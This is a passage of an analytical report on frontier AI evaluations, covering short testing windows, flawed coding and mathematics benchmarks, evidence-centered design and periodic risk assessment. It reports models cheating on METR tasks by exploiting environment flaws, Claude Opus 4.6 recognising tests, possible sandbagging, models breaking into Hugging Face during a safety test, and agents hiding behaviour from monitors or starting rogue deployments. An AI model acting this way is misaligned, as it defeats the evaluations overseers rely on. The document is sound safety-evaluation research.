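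Elicitation also takes time, and it can determine the outcome of an evaluation. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level computing code, and treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work), the model made the code 427 times faster. That was more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard scaffold, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold. An evaluator who only had time for the standard scaffold would have reported that the model fell short of the 40-hour mark.

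METR tried two other scaffolds on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and thought both were worse than its own. But it couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, so it didn't get a perfect comparison before the assessment ended.

Then somebody has to read what the model did. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped catch many cases of cheating. This is much faster than having people read everything, but people still have to check what the AI flags. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it flagged 27 of the 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 as cheating. Marking those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

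With GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered far more. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of these numbers robust. More days would have helped METR read more runs, but probably wouldn't have settled the estimate. The model was exploiting flaws in the test environment, so the tasks would have needed repair.

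Writing up comes last, and the time it takes is easy to underestimate. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its posts on both models. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions, but the review still takes time. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, puts the quickest automated tests at a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. By that measure, three working days is too short for even the lightest evaluation, unless the evaluator narrows the question a great deal.

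### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals its developer doesn't want, for example by deceiving people or undermining their oversight. Anthropic published a summary of the testing that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output very often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. It also asked that nobody treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

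Apollo first had access to the model on Saturday 24 January, and Anthropic released it on 5 February, which left eight full weekdays in between. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest, according to miclchen.

The model might have behaved well because it was well aligned or because it recognised the test, which in ECD's terms is a rival explanation that Apollo couldn't exclude. Another week with the same tasks would have produced more good behaviour that either explanation could account for. Apollo needed new tasks to distinguish between the two explanations, and designing tasks is the slow part of the work. So time was the obstacle, but a somewhat longer window might not have been enough.

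UK AISI faced the same difficulty in its three working days but handled it differently. It tested only whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage on its own set of tasks. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed each model two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. UK AISI published these results with a warning that Opus 4.6 might behave differently in real use.

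Both responses seem defensible. UK AISI made a narrow claim that its evidence could support, while Apollo had been asked about alignment more generally and didn't think its evidence supported any claim. Readers of the narrow claim may remember "no sabotage" and forget the rest. Apollo avoided that risk, but Anthropic then had to make its decision without Apollo's assessment.

This test measured how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability level describes what it can do. But the same doubt can arise if a model recognises a capability test and deliberately underperforms. METR found no signs of this in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, although it called its evidence weak.

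### Twenty business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, suggests a much longer window. As miclchen quotes it, Appendix 3.4 calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for assessing substantially novel systems.

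Compared with a benchmark of 20 business days, or four weeks, UK AISI had three business days for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had fewer than 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its draft. GPT-5 comes closest, with 20 full weekdays between METR's first access and the release, but it isn't clear that METR kept its access for the whole period.

These shorter windows don't necessarily break the Code. "Appropriate for most" allows exceptions, and a developer could argue that a model released ten weeks after its predecessor isn't substantially novel. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also don't need outside evaluators if they can show that their model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

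Four weeks would be enough for a test that is ready in advance, with room for a late bug and a complete second run. It would be too short for a model that went through all three tiers of UK AISI's early plan, which would take more than 20 business days. Under that plan, a surprising result in the automated tests would lead to one or two weeks of partly manual testing, and if that was also concerning, to several weeks of expert work. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools and public benchmarks to find obvious problems, but usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests.

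Longer windows require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the model can change so much during 20 business days that evaluators test something quite different from the released version. This is a real problem, but the model also changed during METR's two-week window. The developer could give evaluators early checkpoints for practice and then guarantee a minimum number of days with the final version.

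The pace of releases makes this harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model stayed at the top at about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. An evaluator who spent four weeks on each new leading model would have about three weeks in every seven left to build and repair tests. In practice it would be worse, because developers don't coordinate their releases. In November 2025, UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 the day before METR sent off its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so one team doing both jobs would have had no break between them.

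### In-house teams see the model earlier

A developer's own evaluators can start testing earlier than the last few weeks before release. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 throughout training. Some had normal safety training, and others were "helpful-only", without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Different snapshots did better in different fields, so Anthropic used the highest score from any of them in its final capability assessment. An outside evaluator who gets one checkpoint for three days can't compare snapshots this way.

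In-house teams can also organise trials with people. Anthropic gave 20 biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows. Some used the model, and others had only the internet. Anthropic ran another trial in which experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus.

But their schedules are also tight. Participants in the virus trial had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, while those in the earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had four. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical errors, and the Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.6. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the newer model was less helpful or its users had too little time. Setting a fixed number of days in the task model would have prevented this ambiguity.

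Starting early evidently doesn't remove the rush at the end. Anthropic also left out 3 of the 40 challenges in a public cybersecurity benchmark, partly for lack of time. And it used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating that same model, "under time pressure". Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk for this model, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

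### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 the US government announced that it would test more models before release. According to a newsletter article, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide models with few or no safeguards, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2024. A multi-agency federal group that CAISI oversees would test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements are voluntary, and the government didn't disclose their details, so there is no public minimum number of days for testing.

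The agreements give government testers access to more companies' models, but it is doubtful that they give anyone more time. The complaints Axios reported about shrinking windows came two months later, although they may be from private evaluators whom the agreements don't cover. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows and limited access both result from a voluntary system in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

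A team with government resources can still get a lot done in a week. In its window for testing Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI ran hundreds of cybersecurity challenges, worked with experts on real tasks, and found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It presumably had most of the challenges ready before the model arrived.

Some evaluators think the release date is the wrong deadline. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a smart misaligned model will do harm during training or internal testing, before its public release. He and others want outsiders to test models during training. METR has begun to assess developers' risks in exercises that last a month or more, in addition to evaluating individual models.

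In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, who would come from outside organisations and work within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests why this could help. METR wants to know whether training is teaching models to hide bad behaviour from the systems that monitor them. It says nobody can find this out through a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

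The pledges were less than a month old in early October, too recent to have had much effect on published evaluations. How much time they add will depend on what the embedded evaluators are allowed to do. If they can only review the company's own results, an outside institute will still have to run its tests in the last week or two before release. If they can test checkpoints during training, they could find broken tasks and try different scaffolds months before the final model is ready.

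## What goes wrong when the design work is skipped, and would evidence-centered design prevent it?

Between February and July 2026, reviewers found serious flaws in two well-known coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark. The people who built these benchmarks don't appear to have used ECD, and its absence seems to explain some of the flaws. Others are ordinary mistakes in single tasks, which a team with a complete set of ECD documents could also have made.

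### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each problem comes from an issue that the maintainers of an open-source Python project had already fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes two sets of hidden tests, one for the fix and one to check that nothing else broke. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

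By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the problem didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

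In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another problem, the maintainers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. The audit also couldn't find tests that are too lenient, because models pass them and those problems were never selected.

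OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

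OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, partly to ground discussions of AI safety, as it explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes flaws that the filter missed.

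*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This is probably lower than OpenAI's figures partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents put these tasks at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put them at 9.4%. Without them, OpenAI's two figures would be about 23% and 25%.

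The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can't explain all of those, because they affected only 69 tasks (9.4%). The model may have guessed what the tests required or had access to the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of code changes.

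### FrontierMath

FrontierMath should have been safer, because expert mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch and vetted them, and all but a few are private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count was higher after human checks. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June update that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12.

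According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the errors did little harm to people who only wanted to know which model was best. They would matter more to a developer that tied a safety decision to a fixed score, because faults in the test could keep a model below that score.

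### Undefined and contested concepts

An audit of one benchmark can't show how common such problems are. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts chose the final set and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

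Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the concept they were measuring. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is an example. So about 59% of the papers had either no definition (21.8%) or a contested one (37.4%).

Other weaknesses came later in the design. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

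These percentages are approximate because most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which probably include many of the tests used in release decisions.

Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review in *The Benchmark Trap* and conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless. That seems too strong, because researchers can choose one definition of a contested concept, state it clearly and measure it well. The problem arises when readers assume that two tests with the same label measure the same thing.

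In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept, and compared how each one ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. This doesn't prove that any one benchmark is bad, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other.

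In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, using the same scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A capability level based on such tests could partly reflect how well a model does with multiple-choice questions rather than the capability being measured.

On BBQ, a test of social bias, poor reasoning can look like bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score agrees more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

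### Which of these failures would ECD have prevented?

Each failure above arose at a particular step between the claim and the scoring rules.

| Failure | Step where it arose | What ECD asks for at that step | What designers would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined or contested concept (about 59% of 445 benchmarks) | Specifying the claim | A claim precise enough to settle with evidence | Agreement from the people who will use the result |
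| BBQ answers that could come from poor reasoning | Deciding on evidence | A list of rival explanations | Extra tasks that separate bias from poor reasoning |
| Solutions in the training data (SWE-bench Verified) | Deciding on evidence | The same list, with prior exposure on it | Private tasks or checks for memorised answers |
| Tasks taken only from easy-to-get datasets (12.3%) | Developing tasks | A task model that covers the whole claim | Time to write new tasks |
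| Tests that require unstated details (35.5% of 138 audited problems) | Writing scoring rules | A reason why each check bears on the claim | Trial runs with correct solutions |
| Tests for issues missing from the problem text (18.8% of the same 138) | Linking tasks to scoring rules | A documented match between the two | A check of every task |
| Errors in FrontierMath problems (42%) | Developing tasks and scoring rules | Pilot testing | Independent solvers |

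The strongest case for ECD is that it makes designers define the concept they are testing. Evidence can't settle the claim "this model is harmless" until the designers specify who might be harmed and in what kind of use. That discussion could take a few days, before anyone has paid for tasks. But other methods also require a definition. Branford and Kraft describe a framework by Wallach and colleagues in which designers must settle on one definition, for one purpose, before they build the test.

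It is less clear whether evidence-centered design would have prevented contamination. A designer who listed rival explanations in 2023 would probably have included the fact that models train on public code. But listing it wouldn't have removed the code from the training data, so the designer would still have had to pay for private tasks or accept a weaker claim.

It's harder to judge whether ECD would have prevented the overly strict tests. The maintainers wrote them to check one particular change to their own software, and the benchmark's creators reused them to measure ability. Under ECD, someone would have had to explain what each check shows about a model's skill, and it's hard to see how they could have justified requiring the name "get_annotation". So the team would probably have seen the problem with reusing these tests. But a team can write "the tests accept any correct fix" in its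 evidence model and still have dozens of scoring scripts that reject some correct fixes, so somebody has to check the scripts one at a time.

Reading the scripts may not be enough either. OpenAI set up its 2024 review to remove this kind of flaw, but it missed at least 82 bad problems. A better check is to have engineers solve the task without seeing the tests, then score their work the same way as the model's. If several good engineers fail, the designers know to inspect that task and its tests. Teams that pay for human baselines can add this check for little extra money.

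A pilot on a weak model is less useful for finding flawed tasks, because a model that fails nearly everything also fails the sound ones. That may be why the flaws in SWE-bench Verified were easier to notice when scores were near 80% and the broken problems made up a large share of the remaining failures.

Piloting is part of ECD's implementation layer, so a team that skips it hasn't done full ECD. But careful test developers pilot their questions whether or not they use ECD. The method's distinctive contribution is the written argument, and a better one wouldn't have corrected FrontierMath's faulty problems. The people who wrote the problems knew their field, and the claim being tested, that a model can solve very hard mathematics problems, is fairly clear. Independent mathematicians could have found the errors. AI models can increasingly do this too, and they flagged most of the errors for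 Epoch and 286 suspect tasks for OpenAI.

### Does ECD produce more valid tests in education?

Supporters of evidence-centered design (ECD) often say that it improves measurement. A primer from CIRCL, a research centre for learning technology, claims that ECD reduces trial and error and "leads to better measures". Snow and colleagues present it as a way to improve validity. Zieky argues that ECD builds validity into the design process because designers have to connect each task to a claim, which makes it easier to notice when a task measures something irrelevant.

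These arguments are reasonable, but they aren't comparative evidence. Brennan's "bake-off" between ECD and traditional methods could supply some, if the organisers also checked which test's scores better predicted what students could do elsewhere. Published studies of this kind are hard to find, and there may be none.

The Minnesota science project was probably the best opportunity to find out how ECD improves the quality of large tests. CADRE lists this among the project's aims, and the project's partners ran several studies inside Pearson's test-development process, but CADRE's summary gives no results. The project also had to keep the existing test specifications, the look of the tasks, the timelines and the scoring procedures, so even a clear improvement would have shown only that parts of ECD can help an existing test.

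Later checks would be needed even if ECD had a clear benefit. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 1 Validity*, from the technical documentation of a US school-testing programme, describes validation as starting with test design and continuing through field testing, scoring and analysis of the questions.

ECD may have more room to help in AI than in schools, since barely half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of validity. But this is a guess, and nobody has measured whether ECD does help.

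### False alarms and missed capabilities

OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. It doesn't name a wrong decision that resulted from the coding benchmarks. Still, the two main kinds of flaw can lead to opposite errors. Tests that are too strict can hide a capability the model has, while lenient tests and leaked solutions can cause a false alarm by making a model appear to reach a capability level it hasn't reached.

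In the invented test of three-day engineering work, the committee concludes that a model has reached the level if it succeeds on at least 14 of 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 70% does this about 61% of the time. If six of the tasks (30%) have tests that reject every correct solution, the model has to solve all 14 of the others, and its chance of doing that is less than 1%.

If the same six tasks accept any answer, scores are too high instead. With 20 sound tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% reaches the level about 0.6% of the time. With six automatic passes, it needs only 8 successes in the other 14 tasks, and its chance rises to 15%.

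For the most severe risks, missing a capability is probably much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm costs the developer money, because it may delay a release or add safeguards the model didn't need, and it takes up the time of scarce experts. But the developer has a strong reason to look for the mistake and can run more tests. If an evaluation misses a capability, the developer may release the model without the right safeguards, and much of the harm would fall on other people. The developer also has less reason to check a result that allows the release.

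The decision rule should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of *F*, a miss causes a loss of *M*, and the evaluators put the probability that the model has reached the level at *p*. Treating the level as reached has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and treating it as not reached has an expected loss of *pM*. The first is smaller when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act as though the model has reached the level once *p* passes 10%.

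The committee in the example wanted 95% confidence before it would say "reached". If the developer treats any less certain result as permission to release, it implicitly treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Few developers would defend that ratio for a biological weapons test. But designers who don't have to write down why they chose 95% could still adopt the ratio by accident, because 95% is a familiar number.

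## Can the design work be finished before the model arrives?

Most of the design work can be finished before the model arrives. In the earlier estimate for the three-day engineering test, only 120 of the 4,268 hours, or about 3%, had to wait for the new model. This is the best reply to the objection that full ECD takes too long, and Zieky's account of the method supports it. He expects ECD's documentation and model-building to take longer than traditional practice at first, but to make later tasks and test forms more likely to match the earlier ones.

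This reply works only if a finished design is still good when the next model comes out. Claims and evidence rules may last for years, but several recent task sets have lasted only months.

### New models and old claims

Zieky thinks ECD helps least with new versions of an established test and most with tests of new constructs. He places redesigned tests and new tests of previously measured constructs in between.

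A new AI model usually looks like the easiest of these cases, because only the test-taker has changed. The College Board doesn't repeat its analysis of biology every May for each new group of students. Similarly, the release of a model doesn't change what a skilled engineer can do in three days, so evaluators can keep the claim, the proficiency model and most of the evidence rules.

That stops being true once an earlier model has reached the level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At the lower one, a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to produce weapons that aren't novel. At the higher one, a well-resourced team could use the model to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A trial with novices is good evidence about the lower level but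 gives a committee very little evidence about the higher one. For the higher level, which Zieky would probably call a new construct, the designers would need a new threat model, new tasks, and baselines from some of those few hundred specialists.

A new model's behavior can also point to a new explanation for old results, as happened for Apollo Research when Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test. This is closer to a redesign, in which the claim stays the same but the evidence has to change.

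Anthropic writes that AI is developing too rapidly for it to give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy has also changed often. The second major version came 13 months after the first, the third came 16 months after that, and Anthropic had revised the third four times by July 2026. Many of those revisions may not have changed the capability levels, but someone would have to check each one against the test's claims. Still, ECD allows designers to settle what a claim means and what would count as evidence for it, and choose the tasks later.

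### How long tests last

Within about 14 months of its launch, the best models scored too high on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, for it to tell them apart. The best model solved about 5% of the tier when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

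ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, may not last that long. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. New kinds of tool use can therefore bring a model close to a test's maximum score while evaluators who use only the standard harness still think the test is hard for it. Designers can specify one harness in the task model to keep results comparable, but for a safety decision they should also try the best one available, because missing a capability is usually the worse error.

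METR has had to extend its suite repeatedly. In November 2025 it reported that most of the tasks behind its time horizons took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already do many of them. It released a longer suite in January 2026, but by May it warned on its time horizons page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update in November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who announced the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

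Making the tasks longer extends a suite's useful life by surprisingly little. Suppose a suite gives reliable measurements up to *H* hours, the best model has a time horizon of *h* hours, and horizons double every *d* months. The suite will then last *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, a suite that is reliable up to 16 hours will last eight months if the best model starts at four hours. Each additional four months requires tasks twice as long, and timing people on them costs about twice as much. To add three years, or nine doublings, the designers would need tasks of 8,192 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person.

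Only a test that has to keep measuring the leading model faces this problem in full. If a model solves 20 out of 20 sound three-day tasks, the committee knows it has reached the three-day level, and the high score hasn't made the test useless. But evaluators who are short of time may prefer tasks that are easier than the level they are testing for, and these saturate sooner. A model that fails most four-hour tasks is very unlikely to manage three-day ones, so the evaluators can quickly rule out the three-day level. Once models pass the four-hour tasks, the evaluators can no longer rule it out, and they still have no direct evidence that a model can work for three days.

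Leaks are less predictable. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value because models had trained on some of its answers, which can happen however hard the tasks are. An institute can keep unused tasks private to replace leaked ones, but they won't help against saturation if they are no harder than the tasks in use. Private tasks can also leak, since evaluators who run them on the developer's servers have to trust the developer not to keep them.

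### Old results and new tasks

Evaluators who replace their tasks also have to work out how the new scores relate to the old ones. In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared results for seven models that METR had measured on both its old suite and the one from January 2026. If the new suite had multiplied every time horizon by the same number, a line through the results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). With that slope, a fourfold difference between two models' horizons on the old suite would become a difference of about 5.3 times on the new one.

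Seven models are too few to estimate the conversion precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models in common, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Only 26 of the 62 systems in the preprint's sample had a METR time horizon.

Slightly harder replacement tasks could make a borderline model appear to drop below a capability level. ECD is supposed to reduce this risk because designers write the new tasks from the same task model as the old ones, but whether it would work well enough for AI models is an open question. Evaluators can at least run several older models on each new batch, which takes computing time but requires no new human baselines. Costa recommends choosing models from across the previous range of scores, since seven models of similar ability would provide little information about the rest of the scale.

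### What it costs to keep a test current

Suppose, using numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, that the claims and evidence rules for one capability level take 15 expert-weeks to develop and stay usable for three years, while the tasks take 25 expert-weeks and stay usable for six months. The claims and rules then require an average of 5 expert-weeks a year (15 ÷ 3) and the tasks require 50 (25 × 2), for a total of 55. A team that redid all of this work every six months would need 80 expert-weeks a year ((15 + 25) × 2).

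A new leading model arrives about every seven weeks, or about 7.4 times a year. Each release takes 7.4 expert-weeks for the team that keeps its claims and 10.8 for the team that redoes everything. The table uses the same assumptions but varies how long the tasks last.

| Lifetime of tasks | Expert-weeks a year, claims kept | Expert-weeks a year, everything redone | Per release, claims kept | Per release, everything redone |
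|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 191 | 297 | 25.7 | 40.0 |
| 3 months | 105 | 160 | 14.1 | 21.5 |
| 6 months | 55 | 80 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 12 months | 30 | 40 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 24 months | 17.5 | 20 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Reusing the claims always saves some work, but how long the tasks last matters more. With six-month tasks, the claims and rules account for only 5 of the 55 expert-weeks. If the claims and rules lasted one year instead of three, which seems quite possible given how often Anthropic has revised its policy, the total would rise to 65. Shortening only the tasks' lifetime, from six months to three, would raise it to 105.

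That could happen if AI progress speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If scores on a capability test rose that much faster, tasks that would have taken six months to saturate would take a little over three. The estimate is based on one company's models, some of them unreleased, so it may overstate the change for the industry.

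Long tasks require more work at every stage. In the earlier estimate for the three-day test, the first three layers took 848 hours, or about 21 expert-weeks, and writing, piloting and baselining the tasks took about 83 expert-weeks. If the layers again last three years and the tasks six months, the work comes to about 172 expert-weeks a year, or 23 per release. Delivery would add another 3 expert-weeks per release. A government institute could staff this for a few capability levels, but a small nonprofit probably couldn't do it for many.

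AI models might reduce the work of writing tasks, though the evidence so far is discouraging. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and found none of them useful. Models may still save time on narrower jobs, such as finding errors in tasks written by people.

The average work per release also doesn't show when the work has to be done. If a set of tasks leaks a week before a model arrives, five experts would need about five weeks to write replacements that take 25 expert-weeks. The institute therefore has to start on the next set while the current one is still usable. It could decide when to start by looking at the score of the best model already released. If that model solves half of the tasks, its successor may well solve nearly all of them.

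### Assessment on a calendar

Evaluators can also avoid the rush before a release by assessing risk at regular intervals. In November 2025, METR announced plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" instead of for a single model. It published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about how they used AI agents internally.

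METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. Its own output has shifted the same way, with nine model evaluation reports listed for 2025 but only two for 2026 up to September, along with two of the broader exercises.

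In ECD's terms, the claim in a periodic assessment is about a company over some period, so evaluators can combine evidence from several models, which some claims require. Anthropic's policy treats automated AI research as having reached a dangerous level if, for example, two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace happens in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Evaluators can't establish that by testing one model on a set of tasks for a week. METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic took about 11 weeks and drew on internal data and employee interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

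Anthropic also publishes its own Risk Reports every three to six months, independently of releases. Each report covers all the models that were public, and some that were internal, on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy expects the company to analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the reports come in addition to capability assessments at release. The in-house team therefore still has to run tests before each launch, even if it can write the larger argument with less time pressure.

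The EU's Code of Practice also allows some evidence to carry over. A developer can do without outside evaluators if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies. The developer then needs a warrant for the similarity, because two models with nearly equal scores may still differ in the tools they use or in how often they recognise a test. If a model has reached a level, it is fairly safe to assume that a stronger successor has too, so the developer can keep the safeguards and skip the retest. A finding that a model has not reached a level becomes outdated much sooner, because its successor will usually be stronger.

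More time doesn't guarantee a better argument. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and didn't think it adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. These are faults in the link between evidence and claim, which ECD's early layers are meant to catch. Outsiders may not be able to check that link. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

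### Models that appear between reports

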